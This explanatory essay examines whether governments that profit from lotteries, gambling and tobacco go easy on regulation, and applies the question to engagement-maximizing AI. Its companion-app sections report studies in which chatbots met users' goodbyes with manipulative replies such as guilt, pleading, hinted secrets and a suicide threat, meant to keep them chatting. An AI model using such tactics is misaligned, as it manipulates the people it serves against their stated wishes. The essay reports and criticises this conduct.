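# Fiscal dependence and state incentives to tolerate engagement-maximizing AI

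## What are fiscal dependence and engagement-maximizing AI?

A US state that runs a lottery sets the rules for selling tickets and spends the profits. If it withdraws a game that problem gamblers play heavily, fewer people get into trouble, but the state has less money for schools or roads. Many governments are in a similar position with casinos and cigarettes. The same conflict could now arise with artificial intelligence (AI). The officials who decide how far a company may go to keep people talking to a chatbot work for a government that taxes the company and may own shares in it. This raises the question of whether the money makes them more lenient.

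Fiscal dependence is a government's reliance on one product, industry or small group of companies for money it would find hard to replace. Whether money is hard to replace depends on the government's other revenue as well as the amount. A large country might barely notice losing a billion dollars of tax from one industry, while a town with a casino and not much else could not afford to lose even a much smaller sum. The definition covers only budgets, and anyone can look up what a treasury receives. Whether the receipts soften an official's judgment is a question of motive that requires other evidence, such as votes, delays and internal documents.

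### How public money arrives

Governments collect money from a product in roughly five ways:

- They own the operator and keep the profit, as US states do with lotteries.
- They tax the product itself, with a duty on each packet of cigarettes or a percentage of what gamblers lose.
- They collect general taxes from the companies that make it and from their staff, including the income tax that employers withhold when they pay people in shares.
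- They win legal settlements. Under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, tobacco companies make annual payments to 46 US states.
- They hold shares. Japanese law requires the government to keep more than a third of Japan Tobacco.

The important factor for regulation is how quickly a drop in use reduces public revenue. A state lottery loses its whole margin on every ticket it doesn't sell, and cigarette duty falls in step with the number of packets sold. Corporation tax is less closely tied to use, because a company with many products can lose customers for one of them and still report the same profit. Settlement payments depend on the terms of the contract. If the state owns shares, a proposed rule can cost the public money before any customer changes behavior, because investors expect lower profits and the share price falls.

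### Products that hold attention

Engagement-maximizing AI is an AI product designed or trained to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use it. The most familiar kind is the recommendation feed. When someone opens TikTok or Instagram, software estimates how likely that person is to watch, like or share each video in a large pool, then shows the highest-scoring ones. The person's reactions become data for the next estimates. The scores therefore shift toward whatever keeps a particular teenager watching, even if no engineer knows what that is.

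Other features take away natural stopping points. A feed with infinite scroll has no last page, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system among the features at issue. According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), the Commission thinks a steady supply of new rewards can push people into "autopilot mode", and it could fine TikTok's parent company up to 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission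 turned to Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

A companion chatbot is a chatbot sold or used mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. The company starts with a language model (software that generates text from patterns in a vast body of writing) and adds a persona and usually some memory of earlier chats. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. The definition covers use as well as sale because much of this companionship happens on chatbots that aren't sold for it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that a third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, most of them to general-purpose assistants such as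 ChatGPT.

A general-purpose assistant can become good at keeping users engaged even if nobody designed it to. Developers usually tune these models on the preferences users express in single, short interactions, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a warm, friendly chatbot appeals most in that setting. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behavior toward users, and found that scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

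### Why time is worth money

Advertising ties revenue directly to time spent in the app, because each extra minute leaves room for another ad. Selling messages, images or virtual gifts one at a time works the same way. With a flat subscription, the company needs subscribers not to cancel, but they pay the same for ten minutes as for ten hours, and the ten hours cost the company more in computing.

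Suppose each subscriber pays *m* dollars a month and a share *c* of subscribers cancels each month. The average subscription then lasts 1/*c* months and brings in *m*/*c* dollars. At $10 a month with 10% cancelling, that is $100. If the company reduces cancellations to 8%, the average rises to $125, a quarter more for the same product at the same price. A 5% tax on subscriptions would then bring the government $6.25 per subscriber instead of $5. These figures are invented, but the government's gain from such a tax would always be proportional to the company's.

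Makers of companion apps have a particular reason to care about this. People spend long sessions in these apps but tend to leave in the long run, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

### What companion apps do when users try to leave

Manipulative design uses features that get people to act against their own considered interests by exploiting emotion, habit or error. It is narrower than holding attention, which a good novel also does and which isn't wrong in itself. Researchers have difficulty knowing what someone's considered interests are. De Freitas and colleagues got around this by studying the moment when a user says goodbye, because the user has then stated what they want. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in the three sets they checked contained a farewell, and the rate rose above half in the longest conversations.

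They then audited six popular apps. In 200 trials per app, a language model posing as a user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two people classified the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative: 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. (The figure in the abstract of an earlier draft was 43%.) The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion hinted at a secret, pleaded, demanded an answer, carried on as if nobody had said goodbye, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

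To test whether such replies work, the researchers built a chatbot and had 1,161 US adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received, at random, either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies or a neutral goodbye and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that sent them.

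| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something still to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

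All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. Hinting at something still to tell kept them about six times as long as a polite goodbye, and it worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time, but curiosity explained some of it among people who got the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had carried on, and in three-quarters of them the person had said again that they wanted to go.

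The last column gives reason to doubt that the market will fix this. Pleading and grabbing put customers off, so companies have a commercial reason to drop them. The hint does not put users off, and it holds them longest. Users who see through the hint have some protection, because perceiving manipulative intent weakens the pull of curiosity, according to Harvard VPAL's research summary *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026).

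It is not known whether anyone at these companies wrote the tactics in, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. The tactics could come from instructions to the model, from training on what keeps users chatting, or from the habits of fictional characters in the training data. Flourish showed none of them, which suggests that a company can avoid them if it wants to, though that is only one app.

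Two studies from 2026 examine more than how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) with a fixed script covering sign-up, free use, payment and cancellation. They logged 276 instances of design that served the company against the user's interests, and disagreed about only 23. Many were ordinary sales tricks, like a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". All five apps use in-app currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much they are spending. Three give out currency for opening the app each day, and three have levels that measure the user's "relationship" with the character. When the testers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go, while Linky's and Replika's asked them to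 explain themselves. These were single messages from new accounts, so they show that such responses can occur, but not how often.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chat logs. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. Another woman described a boyfriend character who would pick a fight and block her. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more. The sample is small and was recruited largely through online forums, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. But the second woman's account offers a rare look at a feature that both puts emotional pressure on a user and brings in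 revenue.

### What is known about lasting harm

An extra 82 seconds in a chat is a nuisance, and none of these studies followed people long enough to show whether the extra time adds up to harm. De Freitas and colleagues list long-term use, adolescents and psychological harm as topics for future research.

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the largest experiment on repeated use. They adjusted the inner workings of an open model so that they could turn its relationship-seeking up or down, and had 2,028 adults talk to one setting for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster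 with the relationship-seeking versions. So people came to like the chatbot less but miss it more, a separation of wanting from liking that psychologists also see in addiction. About 23% of participants showed this pattern individually.

The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on their emotional health, though, was zero, with a margin of about a twentieth of a standard deviation either way, which rules out all but a small average effect over a month. A smaller trial had similar results. It had 183 people spend 21 days either chatting daily with a companion or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

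A longer study found worse results but used weaker methods. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up heavy use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the difference. The links are small, and 63% of the original group had dropped out. The later chatbot use, the time with other people and the later well-being were also all measured in the same second survey, so it is quite possible that people whose social lives had shrunk turned to the chatbot afterward. Overall, a month of moderate use probably does the average adult no measurable damage, but the effect of years of heavy use, or of any use by a vulnerable teenager, is an open question.

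### Why the comparison is with lotteries, gambling and tobacco

That uncertainty is one reason people draw comparisons with older products. Lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette, and gambling debts can build for years before a family finds out, but the government collects tax from the first purchase. It can therefore count the revenue in this year's budget and leave the cost to a later one, and for a long time it can truthfully say that the harm isn't proven.

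Revenue from these products also depends on repeat purchases, and on some customers far more than others. Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day pays twenty times as much duty as someone who smokes one. Peter Adams and Charles Livingstone, who study gambling, call the extra earnings from addicted consumers the "addiction surplus". It creates a conflict for regulators, because the rule that best protects the heaviest users also costs the treasury the most.

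It is less clear how well AI fits this pattern. With drugs and gambling, a stronger dose typically deepens dependence, but Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked when a chatbot was moderately effusive, and that the most effusive chatbot put people off. They suspect that for most users, the problem is better understood as chatbots displacing sleep, exercise and friends than as addiction. Unlike a slot machine, a flat subscription limits what a company, and so a treasury, can earn from its heaviest user. Paid messages and in-app currencies remove that limit. The resemblance to gambling is direct in the Linky app, where Rauh and colleagues found slot-machine games and a game in which users spend in-app currency to draw random cards of varying rarity.

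## How can revenue weaken a government's will to regulate?

Revenue can make a government lenient even if no one takes a bribe or doubts that the product does harm. Officials only have to do their ordinary jobs. One department drafts a rule, another estimates what it would cost, and the cost is much easier to see than the benefit. Much of the research on this comes from Australia and New Zealand, where slot machines spread quickly from the 1980s.

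### From a new tax to a ministry's objection

In the 1970s only two Australian jurisdictions allowed gambling machines in clubs, and none allowed them in pubs. By 2015 the country had about 200,000, and they were common in the pubs and clubs of every state except Western Australia. *'Big Gambling'* (Markham and Young, 2015) connects the change to state budgets. Australian states rely heavily on federal money, and as their own tax revenue shrank, gambling offered an income they controlled. About a quarter of what Australians lose at gambling goes to state and territory treasuries, and by 2008–09 this revenue made up 10% of the tax those governments raised themselves.

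Governments plan around money that arrives every year. They hire nurses and start building roads, and if they later lose the money, they have to cut spending or raise another tax. *Minimising the impact of gambling in the subtle degradation of democratic systems* (Adams, 2004) compares this reliance to a person's dependency, in which one relationship crowds out the others. Tobacco tax, for example, can grow until people regard it as a necessary part of state income.

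Suppose someone proposes a rule limiting how much a gambler can lose in a day. Officials estimate the lost tax for each of the next few years and include it in the budget alongside everything else the government wants to pay for. The finance ministry objects because its job is to balance the budget. A health minister who wants the rule has to say where the replacement money will come from. That minister may also have mixed feelings because, as Adams points out, health and welfare departments know that gambling revenue helps fund their other programs.

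These estimates can make a temporary loss look permanent. According to the magazine Inside Story, smoking bans in Australian pubs and clubs reduced gambling revenue, but it recovered within a couple of years. A treasurer would still have had to manage with less revenue until then.

The benefits of a rule are harder to put in the table, as figures from Sweden show. *Gaming Disorders*, a review of research on gambling and video games, reports that gambling addiction cost the country €1.42 billion in 2018, more than double what the government collected in gambling tax. Medical and legal costs were only 13% of the total, or about €185 million. Lost productivity made up 59%, and the remaining 28% was the estimated cost of distress to people's quality of life. If the tax came to between a third and a half of the total cost, it was at least two and a half times the medical and legal bills. A ministry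 that counted only those bills would have concluded that gambling brought in more than it cost. Unemployment does eventually affect the budget, through lower income tax and higher benefits, but no accounts list it as a cost of gambling.

The revenue is on record, but its effect on officials' decisions is mostly an inference. In *Harm promotion* (2011), Livingstone and Adams concluded that the rules for gambling machines in Australia and New Zealand had encouraged heavy marketing and easy access, especially in poorer areas, which they call "harm promotion". They trace the rules largely to governments' need for revenue and to gambling businesses' use of a homely, traditional picture of gambling to make their own trade look legitimate.

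Markham and Young go further, arguing that "Big Gambling" is a single complex of industry and state, and that politics drove its growth more than consumer demand did. Their essay is short and openly polemical, and its main evidence about the states' motive is that the expansion came as budgets tightened. Western Australia, in the same federation, kept gambling machines out of its pubs and clubs, so budget pressure can't be the whole explanation.

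Finland offers a better comparison because one government dealt with three state monopolies at about the same time. For *What is special about gambling?* (2020), Marionneau and Hellman read 143 newspaper pieces about them from 2014 to 2017. The government favored free markets. It continued opening passenger rail to competition and loosened the alcohol monopoly, but merged three gambling operators into one stronger monopoly. Marionneau and Hellman attribute the difference largely to the intertwined interests around gambling. They also note that gambling produces unusually high returns, partly because a large bet costs no more to handle than a small one, and that these returns create financial interests that are hard to reverse. But newspaper coverage can't show what ministers privately wanted, and a gambling monopoly can be a genuine public health policy. EU law allows such monopolies on public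 health grounds.

### How earmarking creates defenders

When a government earmarks revenue from one source for a named purpose, such as schools or sport, it gives people outside the treasury a reason to defend that source. Adams illustrates this with an invented character, Robert, who runs a church project for young people at risk. A local gambling-machine trust gives him a larger grant each year, until he doubts that the project could survive without it. When the government reviews its gambling policy, someone from the trust calls to say that the money might go elsewhere. Robert considers writing to the government to praise the trust, but hesitates because he has heard that more young people in his area are playing the machines. If he writes, he can no longer credibly complain about the machines.

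Robert's case is plausible, but Adams says his scenarios are not evidence of how often this happens. Such grants do exist. In the Australian state of Victoria, pubs pay an extra 8.33% tax on machine revenue into a Community Support Fund. In *‘Playing to extinction’*, Rintoul, McLaren and colleagues (2025) found that the fund had paid A$1.5 million for food relief hubs and A$10,000 toward replacing a funeral service's damaged hearse. In Hong Kong, the Jockey Club, which runs the city's legal betting, funds a center for suicide prevention research.

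Charles Livingstone writes in *Profits from Pain*, an essay on the gambling industry's tactics, that sports clubs and charities quickly come to depend on even a modest share of gambling revenue. They then protest loudly at any threat to it, and few politicians want to be seen cutting off a charity's "lifeblood". Clubs in four Australian jurisdictions, for example, spent only 1.3% to 6.6% of their gambling machine takings on community benefits in 2010–11, according to figures cited by Markham and Young.

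### The addiction surplus

Adams and Livingstone introduced the term "addiction surplus" in 2015. Rintoul and colleagues define it as the returns, after costs, above what a non-addictive product would earn. Adams said in an interview with Freudenberg (2016, in *Moral Jeopardy*) that this extra money lets the industry promote its products and fight reform. Where the government taxes the product, it also receives part of the surplus.

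Problem gamblers' spending can be a large part of the takings from gambling machines. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), a report by the Australian government's independent advisory body, put their share at around 40%. A rule that halved their spending and had no effect on anyone else would be about as well targeted as a rule can be, but it would still reduce takings by 20%. Better drafting could not prevent this loss, because the lost revenue is the money that problem gamblers keep.

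Dependence on revenue may help explain why governments kept choosing school education over limits on price and availability, although the evidence favored the limits. This choice puzzled Adams when he moved from treating addicts to studying policy. Education puts very little revenue at risk, but it also annoys hardly anyone, so money is only one possible reason for the choice.

SocietyInside's *Economic Model of Addiction* (2023) extends this account of the business from tobacco and gambling to social media and computer games. How well the account fits AI products depends largely on whether companies charge by use or charge a flat subscription fee.

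### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical product has annual sales of $1 billion. A proposed rule would cut those sales by 20%, or $200 million, and prevent $150 million of harm. The government would save $25 million of that $150 million on things like treatment and policing. The rest is debt, lost work and misery that people bear privately. Whether the treasury gains or loses depends on the tax rate.

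| Tax on sales | Total tax from the product | Tax lost through the rule | Public spending saved | Net effect on the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 million | $6 million | $25 million | +$19 million |
| 12.5% | $125 million | $25 million | $25 million | 0 |
| 30% | $300 million | $60 million | $25 million | −$35 million |

If *t* is the tax rate, *L* the lost sales and *S* the public spending saved, the treasury's net gain from the rule is *S* − *tL*. The treasury breaks even when *t* = *S*/*L*, which here is 25/200, or 12.5%. A finance ministry looking only at the budget will object to the rule above that rate and should favor it below.

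The formula doesn't include the total harm. If the rule avoided $1.5 billion of harm instead of $150 million, but still saved only $25 million of public spending, the ministry's calculation would not change. If the ministry counted the whole $150 million, the break-even rate would rise to 75%, and the ministry would not object to the rule at a 30% tax.

The revenue at stake is the public money that a particular rule would cost the government. Suppose a 30% tax on a product raises $300 million. A rule that reduced sales by 20% would put $60 million at stake, while a warning label that reduced sales by 1% would put only $3 million at stake. The government depends equally on the product in both cases, but its finance ministry has more reason to fight the first rule because it would lose twenty times as much revenue.

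Revenue at stake is a better predictor of which rules a government will resist than total dependence is. A government that hardly depends on an industry may balk at a rule that costs it a lot, since, as Livingstone observes, even relatively modest revenue can become difficult for a treasury to refuse. Heavily dependent governments can still pass rules that cost them little, though dependence does affect how much a given loss hurts.

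### What the example leaves out

People who stop buying one thing usually buy something else. Suppose that users spend the whole $200 million on other goods, which the government taxes at 10%. The treasury gets $20 million back, and the break-even rate rises from 12.5% to 22.5%. At a 20% tax, a ministry that left this out would object to the rule even though the budget would come out $5 million ahead. Substitution can also reduce what a government gains from legalizing a new product. *Public health effects of gambling*, a research review, notes that new forms of gambling can take so much spending from older ones that net revenue doesn't change. With earmarking, replacement tax may not help the people who object, because it goes into the general budget and Robert's youth project still loses its grant.

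The savings may also go to a different government from the one that loses the tax. If a state collects the tax but half of the $25 million in savings would go to the national health budget, the state's break-even rate falls to 6.25%. Delay has a similar effect when a treasurer faces an election before the savings arrive.

The example also omits the value of users' enjoyment, and most users of a harmful product are not addicts. The Productivity Commission describes gambling as an enjoyable pursuit for many Australians. It also criticized the economic model that had supported a federal ban on online casino games. In the model, some gamblers moved to harmless hobbies after a ban, and this counted as a reduction in harm. But the Commission argued that the people most likely to switch had never had a gambling problem, so the ban only made them worse off. If the rule in the example reduced ordinary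 users' enjoyment by more than $150 million, it would do more harm than good, and the finance ministry would be right to oppose it, even if its motive was to protect revenue.

### Lobbying and jobs

Regulatory capture often produces the same lenient decisions as fiscal dependence. It occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, through lobbying, shared staff or shared outlook. *On gambling research, social science, and the consequences of commercial gambling* (Cassidy, Adams and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual methods in gambling: party donations, campaigns against hostile politicians, commissioned reports and jobs for former officials. Fiscal dependence can lead to leniency without any of these. In 2003, many US states that had sued the tobacco companies only a few years earlier backed Philip Morris in a dispute over an appeal bond because they feared for their settlement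 payments.

Concern for jobs is separate from concern for revenue. A minister may worry about closing a town's largest employer even if the company pays no tax. In the British dispute over betting-shop machines, Cassidy and colleagues observed that the state was reluctant to limit supply if opponents could present the limit as a threat to jobs. They treat the government's own share of the revenue as a further complication.

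One way to distinguish the motives for opposing a rule is to ask what would end the objection. Replacing the lost revenue would satisfy a treasury but would not help workers who expect to lose their jobs. A captured regulator would probably keep resisting even if the rule cost the budget nothing.

By this test, some famous cases of government leniency seem to result more from lobbying than from dependence on revenue. Rintoul and colleagues report that premiers of New South Wales signed agreements with the lobby group ClubsNSW in 2010, 2014 and 2018, before state elections, promising to leave the clubs' tax rates and gambling arrangements unchanged. Clubs in the state make more profit from gambling machines than pubs do, yet contribute a smaller share of the tax. A government that cared only about revenue would have wanted to raise the clubs' rates, or at least to keep the option open.

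These pressures reinforce each other, since the addiction surplus pays for both the tax and the lobbying. Critics have accused researchers in this field of imagining a capitalist conspiracy. Cassidy and colleagues reply that no conspiracy is necessary, because people pursuing their own interests separately can produce a result that suits the whole industry. That is a fair answer and fits the budget process well, but it makes the theory hard to test. If money can influence a decision without anyone saying so, neither a lenient decision nor the lack of an incriminating memo proves much.

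### The case for a taxed legal market

A government may still have good reason to tax a harmful product. A corrective tax raises the price to discourage use, and the receipts can pay for supervision. Victoria's Community Support Fund gave the state's justice department A$37 million for work on gambling harm and regulation. But the department's work then depends partly on people continuing to gamble.

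A legal market can also draw customers away from worse sellers. Australia's Productivity Commission made this case about online casino games. The Interactive Gambling Act of 2001 made it an offense to offer such games to customers in Australia, but Australians could still legally play on foreign sites. The Commission found that a growing number did so, and that some of those sites operated unscrupulously and gave players few protections. Licensed Australian sites could attract those players and follow stricter standards. A treasury that taxes the licensed sites would also have a financial reason to pursue the unlicensed ones.

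Governments that want the revenue can use the same argument. Before the ban, Australian states and territories had already designed licensing systems for online gambling, partly to secure tax revenue. When the federal government asked them for a voluntary 12-month pause on new services, all but New South Wales and Western Australia refused. The Commission's own case didn't depend on revenue, and it expected legalization to bring in little extra tax because online operators can easily move abroad.

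The Commission also saw a serious risk that legal sites would make online gambling respectable and bring in many people who had never tried it. Some would develop problems, and might then move to foreign sites to escape the limits on the Australian ones. The Commission thought Australia had liberalized slot machines too fast in the 1990s, so it recommended starting with online poker, which it considered relatively safe, and evaluating the results before allowing anything else. Because so little tax was expected, a government could have ended that trial without losing much revenue.

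## What did US states do once they ran lotteries?

From 1894 to 1964, lotteries were illegal in every US state. The last of the earlier lotteries, in Louisiana, had become notorious for political corruption, and by the time it closed, 35 state constitutions prohibited lotteries. New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery in 1964. Seven states had lotteries by 1973, and 45 have them now.

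Each of these states made itself the only seller. According to the National Gambling Impact Study Commission's *Gambling Regulation*, part of a 1999 federal report, states wanted the monopoly profits. In the 1960s and 1970s they also assumed that only direct state ownership would keep criminals out.

### From raffles to scratch tickets

New Hampshire's first game was a raffle in which people bought a ticket, then waited days or weeks for the draw. *State Lotteries at the Turn of the Century* (Clotfelter, Cook and colleagues, 1999) reports that such raffles still made up 99% of lottery sales in 1973. By 1987, daily numbers games, scratch tickets and lotto, with its huge jackpots, had almost entirely replaced them, and by 1997 scratch tickets alone made up 42% of sales. Some states added keno, which can hold a draw every few minutes, and video terminals, on which people can bet as fast as they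 can work the controls. Annual sales per resident in lottery states rose from $43 in 1973 to $184 in 2006, adjusted for inflation and excluding video terminals.

Designers put a lot of thought into lottery games such as lotto. A player who picks six numbers out of 44 has one chance in 7.1 million of getting them all. If nobody wins, the jackpot rolls over, and ticket sales usually rise with it. Designers therefore match the odds to the size of the population, because the jackpot stays small if winning is too easy and players get discouraged if it is too hard.

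Elected officials gave lottery agencies a reason to keep looking for new ways to sell tickets. The federal commission found that lottery directors were under constant pressure to maintain revenue and, if possible, increase it. When North Carolina's lottery earned less than expected in its first year, the governor proposed bigger prizes. The state was keeping about 27 cents of each dollar of sales, so giving players another five cents would raise more money only if sales grew by more than a fifth. The governor and his advisers expected sales to grow that much.

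### Two jobs for one government

Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook, economists at Duke University, have studied this arrangement since the 1980s. In 2006, an average of 60 cents of each dollar spent on lotteries went to prizes, 11 cents to shop commissions and other running costs, and 29 cents to the state. Clotfelter and Cook (2007) point out in *Ends and Means in State Lotteries* that this works like a 41% tax on a product that costs 71 cents. They call such a rate virtually unheard-of, although their earlier figures put taxes on tobacco at 49% in 1985.

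They call the model that every state chose the "Revenue Lottery" and compare it with a "Consumer Lottery", which would serve people who like to play. The two differ mainly in the takeout rate, the share of each dollar that doesn't go back in prizes. If *t* is the takeout rate, *c* the share spent on running costs and *S*(*t*) the sales at that rate, the state earns (*t* − *c*) × *S*(*t*). With running costs of about 10%, it earns nothing at a takeout of 10%, and it earns nothing at 100% because nobody would buy a ticket with no prizes. Revenue peaks in between, and a state running a Revenue Lottery aims for that peak. With a Consumer Lottery, the state would set the takeout just high enough to cover running costs and whatever harm an extra dollar of play does to society.

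State lotteries combine a high takeout with advertising, which makes sense only if the aim is money. A high takeout could also serve to protect people, since it makes gambling expensive, and Clotfelter and Cook call a lottery with a high takeout and very little marketing a "Sumptuary Lottery". States had already taken a different approach with liquor. Eighteen had a monopoly on wholesale liquor, and Clotfelter and Cook say they ran it mainly as a public service.

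States can offer generous prizes without losing revenue, though. In 2006, Massachusetts paid out 72% of ticket sales in prizes, the highest share of any state, and sold $699 of tickets per resident. It kept 21 cents of each dollar, but that came to $144 per resident, compared with about $53 in the average lottery state.

Clotfelter and Cook give a political explanation for why no state chose the consumer model. Some people want to play, and others oppose state gambling whatever it earns. The outcome depends on a third group, which will accept a lottery only if the money does some good. Promoters therefore present the lottery as a source of public funds and usually attach it to a popular cause. Of 44 lottery bills filed in North Carolina between 1989 and 2005, all but a handful earmarked the revenue.

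The cause that the money funds is much less prominent in lottery advertising. Clotfelter and Cook classified 325 television ads from 2005 and 2006 by their main theme. About 30% were direct sales appeals, 21% were about fun and excitement, and only 13% were mainly about the public benefits. Even in states that earmark the money, four out of five ads didn't mention these benefits.

### Advertising outside the federal rules

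Companies that run sweepstakes under the Federal Trade Commission's rules have to publish the odds, but state lotteries don't, because federal truth-in-advertising standards don't cover government agencies. One Arizona print ad gave 60% of its space to a bank deposit slip for $175 million. The small print listed a 1 in 35 chance of winning a cash prize, but that meant any prize, and the ad didn't give the odds of winning the jackpot.

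Congress can evidently restrict lottery advertising through its rules for broadcasters, even if it leaves the lotteries themselves alone. Lottery ads came to radio and television only after a change in federal law in 1975, according to a Tax Foundation timeline. City Journal, a magazine that has argued for banning lottery advertising, explains the exemption by saying that Washington can't regulate the actions of state governments, but that claim is too broad.

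That leaves most regulation of lottery ads to the states that profit from them. A few states require ads to state the odds or forbid misleading claims. In the 1990s, Virginia, Minnesota and Wisconsin went further and banned ads meant to induce people to play. Virginia's lottery nevertheless ran a campaign that seems to have been meant to sell tickets. In it, a detective retraced the events that led people to their winning tickets, beginning in one case with a broken freezer.

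### How much states earn, and from whom

Americans bought nearly $105 billion of lottery tickets in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2008, according to Census Bureau figures in the National Taxpayers Union's *Why Do States Continue to Run Lotteries?* Players got $70 billion back in prizes, and the states kept just under $30 billion. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, describes the remaining $5 billion as advertising, but most of it must be other operating costs, since City Journal puts advertising at a little over $600 million.

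The National Taxpayers Union puts the lotteries' share of total state revenue at less than 1%. A 2016 study by the Rockefeller Institute of Government, cited by City Journal, found an average of 2%, and more than 5% in South Dakota, Oregon and Georgia. The two estimates probably differ partly because they define state revenue differently. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Consider Slapping Limits on Their Lotteries* reports more than 10% for 2014, but that figure counts all ticket sales, including the money paid out as prizes.

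Most states could therefore replace their lottery revenue with a small increase in another tax. By that standard their fiscal dependence is slight, yet they promote lotteries harder than almost anything else they do. Governors and legislators judge lottery directors by revenue, however little it adds to the state budget, and this perhaps explains the pressure to promote lotteries better than revenue's share of the budget does.

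Most lottery revenue comes from a fairly small number of people. Clotfelter and colleagues used a 1998 national survey and found that about half of adults had played in the past year. The top 5% of players accounted for 54% of sales, and the top 20% for 82%. The median player spent $40 a year. If every player had spent only that much, sales would have fallen by 87%.

These numbers are old and depend on players' memory. People reported buying only about half of the scratch tickets that lotteries sold, so the researchers scaled up the answers. Heavy spenders also aren't necessarily addicted, since a player entered the top 5% at $1,040 a year, or $20 a week, which many people can afford. But men, Black Americans, people who hadn't finished high school and people in the lowest income group were heavily overrepresented among the biggest spenders.

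Household spending on lotteries was about the same at every income up to $50,000 and dropped sharply above it, so it took a much larger share of a poor family's budget. The National Taxpayers Union cites a more recent analysis, published by The Economist in 2024, in which people in the poorest 1% of US zip codes spent about $600 a year on average and those in the richest 1% about $150. Clotfelter and Cook think critics' frequent accusation that lotteries target the poor generally doesn't hold up, but a lottery can take more from poor people without targeting them.

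### Do schools get more money?

By the late 1990s, 28 of the 38 lotteries (counting Washington, D.C.) earmarked their revenue, most often for education. Six states that had first put lottery profits into the general fund later reserved them for schools or other purposes.

An earmark controls where the lottery money goes, but the legislature can still change the rest of the budget. Suppose a state spends $10 billion on education and its lottery raises $500 million. The legislature can put the $500 million into schools and move the same amount of ordinary tax revenue from schools to prisons. The schools still have $10 billion, even though every lottery dollar has gone to education as promised. Clotfelter and colleagues concluded that there is no practical way to prevent this when a program's budget is much bigger than the lottery's contribution. The empirical studies they reviewed were consistent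 with such substitution, but that doesn't show that schools gain nothing.

Earmarking for a new program works better because there is no existing budget to cut. Georgia created its HOPE college scholarships with lottery money, and at least four other states copied the idea. But college scholarships go disproportionately to better-off families, even though poorer families provide a disproportionate share of the lottery money.

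Substitution also weakens the common argument that restricting lotteries would hurt schools. If legislators can take tax money out of schools when lottery profits arrive, they can put it back when profits fall. Schools would lose money only if the legislature chose not to do so, but a school board that doesn't trust the legislature would still have reason to worry.

### How Massachusetts cut its advertising

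Massachusetts began selling tickets in 1972 and scratch tickets two years later, and its lottery became one of the most successful in the country. By the 1990s, some legislators were uneasy about it. In 1996, residents of Chelsea, a poor suburb of Boston, spent over $900 each on the lottery, more than $350 above the state average. The attorney general's office had sent minors, some as young as nine, to try to buy tickets, and they succeeded on 80% of attempts.

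Tom Birmingham, who chaired the Massachusetts Senate's budget committee, considered the lottery about as regressive a way to raise money as possible. He later said in the Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts Confounding Relationship with Lottery Advertising* that he would have liked to change that, but it would have been too contentious. He targeted the advertising instead because he thought the state shouldn't be persuading people to gamble. Joe Malone, the state treasurer, fiercely opposed him. Birmingham said treasurers resisted anything that might hurt the lottery's profits.

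The Senate won. Levine (2003), in *Still AMa$$ing Funds?*, a student paper at Duke written with Cook's help, traces the lottery's promotional budget year by year:

| Fiscal year | Promotional budget |
|---|---|
| 1993 | $11.6 million |
| 1994 | $6 million |
| 1995 | $2.8 million |
| 1996 | $700,000 |
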